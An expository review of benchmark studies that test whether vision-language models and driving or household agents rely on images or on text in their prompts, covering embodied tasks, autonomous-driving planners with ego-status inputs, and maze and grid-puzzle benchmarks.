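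The low-level tasks in *EmbodiedBench* offer fewer such substitutes. The navigation prompt doesn't include the location of the agent or the target, and the feedback only indicates whether a movement was possible. On tasks where the target started out of view, GPT-4o completed 55% with images and none without. The manipulation prompt does include the coordinates of every object on the table, but under labels such as "object 3", so the agent needs the image to learn which one is the star. GPT-4o still completed 16% of the manipulation tasks without images, possibly by guessing among the listed positions.

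### Images that help and images that distract

How much an image helps also depends on how it is annotated. The images for the manipulation tasks have numbered boxes around the objects, which match the numbered coordinates in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the 48 basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, and Claude's from 37.5% to 29.2%. In navigation, however, the boxes lowered success, perhaps because they covered details the agent needed to find a path.

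Giving the models more pictures generally didn't help. Adding pictures from the previous two steps lowered performance, especially on manipulation, and so did adding a second camera angle. Higher resolution improved EB-ALFRED scores by 2 to 4 points, but medium resolution worked best on the low-level tasks. Pictures did help when they were part of the worked examples. Claude's success rate on manipulation was 16.7 points higher with two examples that both showed and described the scene than with two text-only examples. The models apparently had some trouble working out how a picture relates to the numbers in an action, and the illustrated examples helped them do this.

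In *Mitigating Cross-Modal Distraction and Ensuring Geometric Feasibility via Affordance-Guided, Self-Consistent MLLMs*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose actions for a simulated food-serving robot, such as picking up a spoon or scooping beans onto tofu pudding. The prompt listed each bowl and its contents, so for one group of 30 tasks the image was redundant. GPT-4o completed 26 of these tasks (86.7%) from text alone but only 8 (26.7%) when it also received the image.

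Thirty tasks is a small sample, but a 60-point difference is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Most of the failures came from misreading the image or from invalid sequences of actions. For example, GPT-4o scooped from the bowl of tofu pudding, or tried to close a small food lift that was already closed. The scoring counted a task as failed if the robot opened or closed the lift without being told to, even if it had served the right food.

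The image stopped harming GPT-4o's performance when Shen and colleagues had the model write down what it needed to achieve before choosing an action. With this chain of thought, it completed all 30 tasks with the image present. GPT-4o had also identified its mistakes when they asked it to explain its choices. It could evidently do the tasks with an image in the prompt, but not reliably when it had to name an action immediately. In *EmbodiedBench*, the agents always describe the scene and reason before they act, which may be why images did not harm GPT-4o's performance comparably there.

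Shen and colleagues also included tasks that require the image, but without chain of thought, GPT-4o did no better with the image on those either. It chose the right bowl by how full it was 20% of the time in both conditions, and by its position 20% of the time without the image and 7% with it. With both chain of thought and images, its success rates rose to 47% for fullness and 37% for position. Shen and colleagues didn't test chain of thought without images, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the images.

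### Chores in unusual situations

Models can learn common household routines from text, so an agent that can't see the room will often be right if it follows a standard plan. *ActPlan-1K* (Su, Ling and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes altered situations in which the usual plan may not work. The benchmark has 1,187 instances of 153 household activities, and each instance includes a written task and several pictures from a simulated home. The vision-language models tested produced worse plans than humans did in both normal and altered situations.

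An altered situation can show whether a model merely repeats the usual routine. But if the text mentions what has changed, the task can't show whether the model uses the image. *LLaPa* (2025), which presents a planning model for this benchmark, describes training one component to identify the clauses about the altered activity. That suggests the written task often states what is unusual, so a model could adapt its plan without using the image. *GaLa* (2026) reports separate scores for normal and altered activities, but those scores have the same problem. A better test would use pairs of tasks with identical text but different images, so that only the image shows that, say, the sink is already full.

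### Black images in 2026

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to such a test. Its benchmark has 870 household tasks, and many requests leave out something the agent has to see. For instance, a request to clean the dirty dishes doesn't identify which ones are dirty. The agent uses high-level actions, which a program carries out. After each action, the agent receives pictures and a message that the action has finished. The message is the same even if the program rejected the action, so only the pictures show whether anything happened.

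Wei and colleagues tested ten models with normal pictures and with black ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of them completed. Its last two columns give the percentage of actions in a reference solution that the agent carried out.

| | Tasks completed, normal images | Tasks completed, black images | Visual gain | Reference actions, normal images | Reference actions, black images |
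|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 6.1 | +36.0 | 70.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.7 | 4.3 | +23.4 | 45.4 | 25.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6 | 7.4 | +14.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 6.4 | +12.1 | 48.5 | 26.0 |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 8.2 | 5.2 | +3.0 | 27.5 | 14.4 |

GPT-6 Astra lost most of its ability to complete household tasks when it couldn't see, even though its actions were as high-level as those in EB-ALFRED. High-level planning therefore doesn't always survive blindness. Blind, GPT-6 Astra did no better than much weaker models. The weaker models had a smaller visual gain mainly because they completed few tasks even with normal pictures. (Humans completed 95.4%.)

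With black images, GPT-6 Astra still carried out 41.5% of the reference actions. Wei and colleagues conclude that an agent can get the procedure from the instructions but has to see the scene to learn what it requires. But hidden requirements can't fully explain the failures, because success also fell on routine tasks whose requests specify exactly what to do, from 42.0% to 4.3% in one simulator and from 37.7% to 7.9% in the other. A likely reason is that the agent couldn't tell which of its actions had worked, which it could have learned from the text in EB-ALFRED.

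Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They kept the images and told the agent after each action whether it had worked. This raised success by 6.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and by up to 12.4 points for other models, while an accurate description of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. An agent given black images would presumably gain even more from being told whether its actions had worked, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

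Testing with black images may also underestimate what these models can do from text, because the prompt still tells the agent to judge its actions from the images. A model that sees only black might waste its limited number of actions looking around. When Wei and colleagues replaced each picture with a caption, GPT-6 Astra completed 14.1% of tasks, more than with black images but far fewer than with normal ones.

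Recent models also depend on vision when they only answer questions about chores rather than carry them out. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 questions about videos of people and robots at work, most of them filmed from a first-person view. The questions cover the preconditions and effects of actions, dependencies between steps and recovery from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the candidate questions, other models screened them, and experts chose the final set. Without vision, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 37.0 to 20.1 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 38.2 to 19.4. On the multiple-choice questions, models without vision scored about 25%, which is what random guessing would give, so the text contained few usable clues. But the researchers also removed written information derived from the videos, so the drop doesn't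 measure the effect of the images alone.

Low-level control doesn't always fail without a picture either. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot arm. Without the main camera image, its success on long tasks fell from 85.2% to 31.8%, but on three sets of simpler tasks it still succeeded 82% to 96% of the time. The arm also has a wrist camera, which the paper removed in a separate test. In one of the simpler sets, the objects always have the same layout and only the target changes. The robot can do such tasks from the instruction and the position of its own arm, because it has already learned where to reach.

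## Do driving models plan from the camera or from the numbers in the prompt?

A model controlling a robot arm can do some tasks without the main camera if it receives the arm's position, and driving models receive similar information about the car's motion. Their input usually combines camera images with text that gives the car's speed, recent positions and route. They output a trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Researchers call the controlled car the ego vehicle, and they call measurements such as its speed the ego status.

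A model can predict a lot from these numbers without the camera. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its DriveMind dataset in which a car moves at 3.7 metres per second through what seems to be a hotel drop-off area, and the model has to predict the next three seconds. If the car kept its current velocity, it would end up 2.6 metres from where the human driver went. But the past velocities in the prompt show that the car has been turning steadily left, and continuing that turn reduces the error to about 1.4 metres. Both errors are calculated from the printed numbers.

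### Open-loop and closed-loop scoring

In open-loop scoring, the model plans a trajectory at each moment of a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far each trajectory lies from the human driver's path. The model always plans from the human's recorded position, so its mistakes can't build up. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator moves the car along the planned trajectory, and the model plans again from wherever the car ends up. If the car drifts out of its lane, the model has to steer it back.

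Extending the recent motion works well in open-loop scoring because cars seldom change speed or direction much within three seconds. The past path also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has started braking for a red light, a model that can't see the light can still plan a stop based on the falling speed in the prompt.

Song and colleagues use the open-loop score of nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded real-world driving, which allows large errors. A three-second prediction counts as a miss only if it is more than 6 metres off at some point. A drive scores zero if more than 30% of its predictions miss. Otherwise,

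score = 100 × (2a + 2b + c + d) / 6

where a and b are 1 if the average and final position errors are at most 8 metres, and c and d are 1 if the average and final heading errors are at most 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). Both guesses for the hotel drop-off are well within these limits.

The closed-loop score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area or makes almost no progress. Otherwise it averages ratings for qualities such as progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. Song and colleagues ran the non-reactive version, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

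### The ego-status finding on nuScenes

Researchers suspected that driving models were exploiting ego status, the car's own motion, before they tested general vision-language models for it. Li and colleagues raised the question in the title of a 2024 paper, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises such studies as finding that planners could do surprisingly well on open-loop benchmarks from ego status alone. Severely corrupting the images hardly changed the plans in these studies, while altering the speeds changed them a lot.

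Newer models still have trouble beating this baseline on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small neural network with ego status and no camera has an average error of 0.32 metres over three seconds. The paper's own planner, which combines a language model with six cameras, has an error of 0.33 metres when the language model receives ego status directly. Without that direct input the error is 0.47 metres, though the component that processes the camera images still receives data about the car's motion. Assuming constant velocity gives an error of 0.61 metres.

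Constant velocity does far worse on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks whether a plan would cause a collision or leave the road. It scores 20.7 out of 100, against 87.9 for GridDriver, and its plans leave the drivable area 42% of the time. An average error well under a metre on nuScenes therefore doesn't imply acceptable driving. But Winter and colleagues give no NAVSIM score for the small network, so a model that had learned to use ego status might still do reasonably well there.

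Ego status isn't necessary for a low error on nuScenes either. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to plan from one frame of the front camera, without ego status. Their best model had an average error of 0.21 metres, and three others had errors between 0.33 and 0.42 metres. They ran each experiment only once. A single frame doesn't show the car's speed directly, so the models presumably inferred a typical speed from the road and the traffic.

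### DriveMind with inputs removed

DriveMind contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, covering 61 kinds of driving situation. The text prompt for each sample gives the ego vehicle's current state, its past path and the next point on its route. Song and colleagues call these three inputs priors. Each sample also includes a chain of thought about lanes, lights and other road users that ends in a driving decision. GPT-4.1 wrote these chains of thought with access to the human driver's future path.

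Song and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different inputs removed. They tested each copy on 14 types of drives, with 200 drives of each type. The table gives the results for three-second plans.

| Inputs and chain of thought | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all text priors, chain of thought | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
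| Images, all text priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| All text priors, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Images, chain of thought, no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| Images, chain of thought, route only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
| Images, chain of thought, no text priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |
| Original model, not fine-tuned | 31.50 | 36.99 | 7.02 |

Song and colleagues mostly compare the blind agent with the one that has both images and a chain of thought. A fairer comparison is between the two agents without a chain of thought, since they differ only in whether they have images. Adding images changes the open-loop score by −0.34 points and the closed-loop score by +0.06. The average error in metres is also almost the same, so the loose limits of the open-loop score don't explain this result. LLaVA-1.6 also did no worse without images.

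The blind agent scored about as well as the agent with images and a chain of thought, even in situations that seem to require sight. On lane changes, its open-loop score was 92.40, against 92.33 for the agent with images. When the car had to wait for a pedestrian to cross, the closed-loop scores were 95.06 and 95.27. A car waiting for a pedestrian has usually slowed or stopped already, and a car changing lanes may already be moving sideways, so the text priors can reveal the manoeuvre.

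It is more surprising that a blind agent does so well in closed-loop scoring, where its early mistakes affect the rest of the drive. The non-reactive simulation probably helps. The recorded traffic moved around a human driver who didn't crash, so an agent that stays close to that driver's path will rarely hit anyone. Song and colleagues also don't state how long each simulated drive lasted. If it was only the three seconds of the plan, the blind agent's mistakes had little time to build up.

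Song and colleagues also changed the images given to the agent that had trained with images, to test whether it was using them. When they substituted a contradictory scene, it scored 92.36 open-loop and 92.27 closed-loop, almost the same as before. Cropping the images and adding noise lowered its scores to 91.86 and 90.79.

Song and colleagues conclude that the agent's planning ability is "effectively visually inert". The scores only partly support this, because the contradictory scene could have shifted many trajectories by half a metre without affecting the open-loop score, which has a limit of 6 metres. Comparing the trajectories themselves would settle this, but Song and colleagues report only scores for this test.

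They also measured attention in a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. As it wrote the trajectory, image tokens received 1.8% of the attention in the final layer, the text priors 27.0% and the chain of thought 19.4%, with most of the rest going to other text. As it wrote its chain of thought, image tokens received 11.5%, slightly more than the text priors. The images may therefore matter more for the chain of thought than for the trajectory, although attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

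### False speeds and mirrored paths

DriveMind's other tests put the text in conflict with the scene. In one, Song and colleagues added a false sideways velocity to the prompt, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v. They compared the shift in the end of the planned path with the distance the car would cover if it really drifted at that velocity for the planning time T:

relative shift = distance between the two endpoints / (δ × v × T)

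A value of 0 means the false velocity did not affect the plan, and 1 means the plan's endpoint moved as far as the false velocity would carry the car. The table shows averages over 300 drives for the agent trained with a chain of thought and reinforcement learning.

| False sideways velocity, as a share of speed | Endpoint shift (m) | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 | 1.47 |
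| 10% | 5.89 | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 | 2.04 |

At 10%, the agent moved the end of its path by almost 6 metres, which could put the car in another lane or off the road. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on DriveMind, moved it by 2.55 metres, with a relative shift of 1.35. It described the scene correctly, for example that the car was in a lane and moving straight, but its trajectory followed the false number.

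Some reliance on the number is reasonable, because all the images in the example prompt come from a single moment and can't show how fast the car is moving in any direction. A careful driver told that the car was drifting would believe it and steer back towards the lane. The agents wrongly steered away from the lane instead and, from 6% upwards, moved even further than the false velocity would have carried them.

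In the other test, Song and colleagues mirrored the past path, so that a car that had been moving left seemed to have been moving right. They did not change the current state. The agent reversed its planned manoeuvre, and so did OmniDrive, a driving model whose designers had tried to reduce its dependence on ego status. In every case they inspected (they don't report how many), the first agent's chain of thought still supported the correct direction while its trajectory went the other way.

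This disagreement suggests that the agent could read the scene but didn't plan from what it read. Replacing the decision in its chain of thought with an incompatible one hardly changed the scores either (92.39 and 92.17).

In GridDriver, by contrast, written explanations affect the plan. Winter and colleagues inserted false sentences into the explanation that precedes the trajectory. A warning about a pedestrian shortened the three-second path by 0.46 metres when a pedestrian was there and by 0.49 metres when there was none. The sentence "Road ahead is free" lengthened a stationary car's planned path by 0.55 metres even when the road was blocked. These shifts are probably too small to affect nuPlan's open-loop score.

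### Obstacles that the human driver never met

Recorded drives rarely test whether a model would brake for something unexpected, because human drivers usually avoid such situations. Cercola and colleagues simulated them to test Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a 6.4-second trajectory. When there was a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's trajectories hit it.

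The model's internal representation of the images contained enough information for a simple classifier to detect, almost without error, whether an obstacle was present. Even so, in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model produced trajectories that hit it. The model often braked, but too late to avoid the collision.

In a closed-loop test, Cercola and colleagues put a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes and let Alpamayo-1.5 replan as it approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four drives to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the car. In a stricter version, they stopped a car that was already in the scene. The model hit that car in 13 of the 24 drives in which it had to brake.

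The researchers removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips to find out what the plans depended on. Removing the motion history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, but this difference mostly disappeared for sideways movement. A single score for the whole trajectory would hide this pattern. The pattern makes sense because past speed is a good guide to future speed, while the next bend is easier to see than to infer from the past path.

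Results for the same model can also depend on how it is scored. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed, degraded or rearranged the visual input of a planner that also receives three seconds of motion history. The paper reports different patterns of dependence on vision in open-loop scoring on nuScenes and in closed-loop safety tests, and warns that the usual evaluations may give only a partial view.

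### AppleVLM without its cameras

Some driving models can't drive without sensor input. In *AppleVLM*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their system in closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its inputs are camera images, laser distance measurements (LiDAR), a planning component's map of possible routes through the traffic, and a navigation instruction in words. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each traffic violation.

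| Inputs to AppleVLM | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.2 | 67.1 | 0.89 |
| No camera images | 29.8 | 52.2 | 0.57 |
| No LiDAR | 33.6 | 55.1 | 0.61 |
| No planning component | 41.3 | 59.9 | 0.69 |
| No language | 31.9 | 47.2 | 0.59 |
| Language only | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

With language alone, the car completed about 3% of its route, and it broke few rules because it hardly went anywhere. Removing only the camera images lowered the score by 29.4 points, even though the model still had LiDAR data about its surroundings.

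AppleVLM's 2.6 and DriveMind's 92.54 both come from text-only conditions, but the texts have little in common. AppleVLM's text is an instruction such as "Go straight at intersection", without the speed or past positions needed to extend the car's recent motion. Its result shows that a car can't drive on directions alone, but not how AppleVLM would perform if it also had DriveMind's numbers. Han and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the system for each condition. If they only switched inputs off, part of each drop may have occurred because the system was never trained with those inputs missing.

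### Cameras for planners that already know the scene

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (November 2026) instead evaluates privileged planners, which receive the true positions of vehicles and pedestrians, the lanes, the route and the traffic lights, so they don't have to recognise anything. The researchers added a front camera to five of these planners and measured how their results changed on Bench2Drive, which runs closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, and on NAVSIM, which uses real drives.

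| Planner | Bench2Drive, without camera | Change with camera | NAVSIM, without camera | Change with camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | −2.14 | 87.88 | +1.61 |
| Diffusion Planner | 58.78 | −0.73 | 87.51 | +0.85 |
| BEV-RGB | 51.10 | −2.80 | 76.65 | −1.19 |
| BEV-Mask | 41.30 | +0.46 | 64.14 | +6.88 |
| InstructDriver | 57.16 | −0.06 | 77.66 | −0.47 |

Four of the five planners got slightly worse on Bench2Drive, while three improved on NAVSIM. The researchers suggest that real images may contain useful cues that the scene data leaves out. A simulator's scene data is nearly complete, so a rendered image adds little. But BEV-Mask, the weakest planner on both benchmarks, had by far the largest gain, possibly because it had the most room to improve.

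The image is largely redundant for these planners, as it was for household agents whose prompts described the room, so a near-zero gain from adding it is unsurprising. InstructDriver is the only one of them built on a language model, and it receives the scene as text. The camera made almost no difference to its results on either benchmark.

The same paper lists a Bench2Drive score of 85.07 for SimLingo, a camera-based model with a language component. That is about 20 points higher than the score of the best privileged planner. A model can therefore drive well in closed loop from camera input, and perfect knowledge of the scene doesn't guarantee good driving.

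### The score, the motion history or the training?

What happens during a test seems to matter more than whether it is scored in open or closed loop. In DriveMind, the visual gain was close to zero in both. Cercola and colleagues added stationary cars that Alpamayo-1.5 could not predict from its motion history, so its weak response to the images led to collisions. A non-reactive replay of ordinary traffic contains few events that the motion history cannot predict.

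The scoring method affects how important the text priors look. Removing them lowered the DriveMind agent's score by 38 points in open-loop scoring but only 13 in closed-loop scoring. An agent that drives somewhat slower than the human did can still drive safely, but it ends up far from the human's position, which open-loop scoring penalizes.

The supplied motion history has a larger effect. DriveMind's agents lost 10 open-loop points without the past path, another 25 without the current state, and 3 more without the route. The current state includes the speed, which the images can't show. If an agent misjudges its speed by 1.5 metres per second, its plan will be 4.5 metres off after three seconds, which is close to the 4.6-metre average final error of the agent without text priors. Much of that agent's collapse may therefore come from not knowing its speed rather than from failing to use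 the images. Several successive frames would have made the comparison fairer. Without an agent trained on neither images nor text priors, it is also unclear how much of the closed-loop score of 79.19 came from seeing the road.

Because of this advantage, training probably teaches the model to rely on the text. Song and colleagues trained their agents to imitate human drivers, and the text priors alone predict the human's path to within a third of a metre on average. Images can improve little on that, so training does little to make the model use them. AppleVLM also learned by imitation, but its text contained no motion numbers, so it had to rely on its sensors.

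Reinforcement learning didn't end the reliance on text priors in DriveMind. Song and colleagues rewarded the original model for accurate positions and speeds, and it reached an open-loop score of 77.84 with text priors but only 27.84 without them. They write that the second score is well below the untrained model's. This is true in open loop, where the untrained model scored 31.50, but in closed loop the trained agent did better, with 55.44 against 36.99. Song and colleagues also rewarded agents for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and road users. The agents learned to mention more than 70% of them, but a 10% false sideways velocity still moved the ends of their paths by 4.4 to 5.8 metres.

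Fine-tuning on driving data can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o followed the false velocity without such training. Its relative shift was 1.35, compared with 2.17 for the fine-tuned agent. This would fit a general tendency to rely on numbers in the prompt, which training on recorded drives strengthens. But the two models differ in much more than training on DriveMind, and Song and colleagues didn't run the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning.

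## Do models plan worse from a picture than from a description of it?

In driving, the prompt often gives the car's speed, which a single camera frame can't show. Mazes and grid puzzles avoid this mismatch because a few lines of text can describe the whole board. So researchers can give a model the same puzzle as a picture or as text, and any difference in score should come from the form of the input.

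Here is a maze of nine squares as text, where S is the start, G the goal, # a wall and each dot an open square:

```
S . #
# . .
. . G
```

The shortest route takes four moves, for example right, down, down, right. The picture version could be a square of nine tiles, with a small figure in the top left corner, a treasure chest in the bottom right, two brick tiles and five sandy ones. To plan from it, a model has to work out how many rows and columns there are and what each tile shows. If it places the upper brick tile one position too far left, the start appears to have walls to its right and below it, and the model concludes that there is no route. Its answer is wrong even though it used the picture and its reasoning was sound. A lower score from pictures therefore can't show that a model ignores them.

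Small reading errors add up. If a model reads each tile correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all nine tiles of a 3-by-3 board correctly 91% of the time. The figure falls to 53% for an 8-by-8 board and 2% for a 20-by-20 board. The image encoder can make reading harder. In Gemma 3's image format, each tile of a 20-by-20 board would be about 45 pixels wide, so a visual token covering 56 pixels would mix neighbouring tiles. In a text description, the writer has already identified the tiles for the model.

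### A picture beside a complete description

In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (2024), Wang, Ming and colleagues used this design for a benchmark called SpatialEval. They asked models questions about maps, mazes and grids of animals, giving them the text, the picture or both. The text always contained everything needed for the answer, so the picture was redundant when models had both.

Removing the redundant picture raised the scores of five of six open models on the animal grids. LLaVA-1.6-34B improved from 39.0% to 59.1%. Replacing the picture with random noise also helped most models. But GPT-4o scored 98.9% on the same task with both inputs, so a redundant picture doesn't always lower accuracy. Among the proprietary models, neither text alone nor text with pictures was consistently better.

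Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely less on the picture when the text is sufficient, but one of their tests shows that some models still used it. When they substituted a picture of a different animal grid, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B's score fell from 58.8% to 41.6%, although noise had raised it to 61.5%. The text still gave the right answer, so the wrong picture must have influenced the model. On the mazes, a wrong picture lowered scores only slightly, but many of those scores were already close to guessing. The maze questions also didn't require planning, since they asked about things like the number of turns in an existing route.

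### Puzzles from *The Witness*

*SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that do require planning, modelled on those in the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start point to an end point. The line can't cross itself, and symbols on the board add rules. For example, the line may have to separate black squares from white ones, or touch exactly two sides of a cell that contains two triangles.

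People solved 98 of 100 puzzles. The best model in May 2025, o4-mini, solved 15.8% of 500 puzzles from text when the prompt included a worked example. Without the example, it solved 12.6% from text and 5.6% from screenshots. The fair comparison is between these last two scores, which differ by 7 points, or 35 puzzles, and it is the one Kaesberg and colleagues make.

Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, April 2026) turned the same puzzles into Spatial-Gym, an environment where the model makes one move at a time and receives the updated board after each one.

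| Model | Form of the board | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (language model) | Text | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (vision-language model) | Text | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture | 2.8% |

According to the paper's appendix, a picture replaces the text version of the board in the last condition. The model still receives its coordinates, its legal moves, the rules and the definitions of any shapes in words. The main text describes this condition as text plus images and suggests that the model can't connect the two well. But the 7.4-point drop comes from changing the form of the board, and it doesn't show how the model would do with both the picture and the full text version.

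A score of 2.8% is also close to chance, since an agent that picks legal moves at random solves 2.4% of the puzzles. A program that takes the shortest route and ignores the symbols solves 6.4%. Because Qwen3-VL-32B had its legal moves in text, it could have scored 2.8% without using the picture. It did solve about 12% of the easiest puzzles from pictures, compared with about 35% from text. Kaesberg and colleagues didn't test the model with the coordinates and legal moves but no board, which would have shown whether the pictures helped.

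Part of the drop may come from conflicting prompts rather than from vision. In the printed prompts, the general instructions for the picture condition use the number 1 for "right", while the message format for each step uses 1 for "up". The other three directions conflict too. If the researchers ran the prompts as printed, a model that followed the general instructions and answered with a number would have moved the wrong way. Models could also answer with the name of the direction, so it is unclear how often this happened.

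### Adding labels to the picture

If a model fails because it misreads the board, making the board easier to read should help. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, on the original one-answer version of the puzzles. They kept the puzzles the same but marked the start and end with letters, added row and column numbers along the border, or did both. They also made two versions with coordinates printed in every cell, one of which replaced the symbols with words such as "star".

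The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the four strongest of seven open models. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published scores, show how much of the gap between picture and text each version closed:

share of gap closed = (score − original picture) / (text − original picture)

A share above 100% means that the model did better from the labelled picture than from text.

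| Form of the board | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM 4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Start and end marked | 32.6 (77%) | 23.0 (58%) | 9.2 (49%) | 2.6 (22%) |
| Row and column numbers | 16.8 (10%) | 12.0 (15%) | 9.8 (53%) | 1.2 (3%) |
| Both of these | 45.8 (133%) | 35.0 (104%) | 22.4 (140%) | 7.6 (89%) |
| Coordinates in every cell | 47.8 (142%) | 40.0 (124%) | 25.0 (158%) | 12.8 (159%) |
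| Coordinates, words for symbols | 48.4 (144%) | 37.6 (114%) | 26.2 (167%) | 10.6 (130%) |
| Text | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 8.4 |

The other three models solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles in every form, including text. Labels can't help much if a model can't solve the puzzle even after reading it.

Most of the improvement came from finding the line's start and end points correctly. With the original pictures, 11.8% of routes connected the right two points, averaged over all seven models, compared with about 90% when every cell contained its coordinates. In a separate recognition test, Qwen 3.5 397B identified the end point 48% of the time and breaks in the grid lines 21% of the time.

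The answer format probably made the task harder. Models had to list the coordinates of every point on the route, in a system that numbers both the lines and the cells, so a board three cells wide has columns 0 to 6. The text version has a separate entry for each position, but the original picture doesn't show the numbering, so a model might locate the end point correctly and still give the wrong coordinates.

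Another experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues shows that the models were using the pictures but misreading them. The researchers drew grid lines on the board and left a blank margin where the row and column numbers would go. Qwen 3.5 397B scored 15.8% with grid lines and no margin, but only 4.4% with the margin. The three models in this experiment often placed the start or end exactly one step from its true position. They apparently counted the margin as part of the board, which a model that ignored the picture wouldn't do.

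The best labelled pictures beat text by 4 to 10 points for these four models, so pictures aren't inherently a worse basis for planning. But the picture and the text no longer have the same content. Printed coordinates mean the model doesn't have to count positions, as it still does in the text version. When the picture uses words in place of symbols, the model is also partly reading text from an image.

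Models that read the board correctly still failed many puzzles. Even with the best labels, the strongest model solved fewer than half of the puzzles, and scores dropped sharply on the hardest ones. Across models and forms of the board, the share of puzzles solved correlated strongly (0.96) with the share of boards on which the model identified every symbol, but less (0.51) with average accuracy per symbol. We would expect this if a single misread symbol can ruin a plan, although stronger models may simply be better at both recognition and planning.

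### Separate tests of seeing and planning

*VSP*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, splits the task into smaller questions instead of changing the picture. In its mazes, a player has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Models also had to say whether a given square was safe, where the player was relative to the goal, which written description matched the picture, and whether a given series of moves was safe.

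| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a 3-by-3 maze | 93% | 71% | 68% | – |
| Solves an 8-by-8 maze | 27% | 28% | 23% | – |
| Is this square safe? | 66% | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| Where is the player relative to the goal? | 91% | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| Which description matches? | 96% | 97% | 58% | 25% |
| Are these moves safe? | 80% | 79% | 74% | 50% |

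Gemini and Claude nearly always chose the right description of the whole maze, but they were much worse at judging a single square. Choosing a description may be easier because one visible difference is enough to rule out a wrong option. To judge a square, the model has to find it by its coordinates, such as row 3, column 3, and this may be the same difficulty that appeared with the labelled boards. A fine-tuning result also suggests that the single-square question tests more than whether a model can see holes. After training, LLaVA solved 60% of the mazes from pictures but still judged only 53% of single squares correctly.

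The question about a series of moves doesn't isolate planning either, since the model still has to read the maze from a picture. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the pictures with sentences or tables that gave the position of everything in the maze. Scores rose clearly on every task, but Gemini still did poorly on those that required reasoning, so its failures on the full task came from difficulty with both reading the picture and reasoning about the maze.

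Grover, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *CoSPlan*, gave models two pictures, one of the starting state and one of the goal. The model also receives a list of actions already taken, one of which is usually a mistake, such as an illegal diagonal move in a maze. It has to choose which of five continuations corrects the mistake and reaches the goal. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a later revision gives these scores for models that wrote out a chain of thought:

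| % correct | Maze | Stacked blocks | Shuffled photograph | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 31.5 | 49.3 |
| Humans | 95.7 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 42.1 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than people on two of the four tasks. People scored only 42.1% on household objects, so some of those questions may be unclear. The maze and block tasks are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models.

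Most models did much better when Grover and colleagues described the mazes and blocks in text. But the pictures can't be the only problem, because GPT-4o was almost perfect when the list of actions contained no mistake. One wrong option also reaches the goal without undoing the mistake, and Intern-VLM 2 chose it 43% of the time in one setup. A model that chooses it may have understood both pictures but misjudged what counts as a correction.

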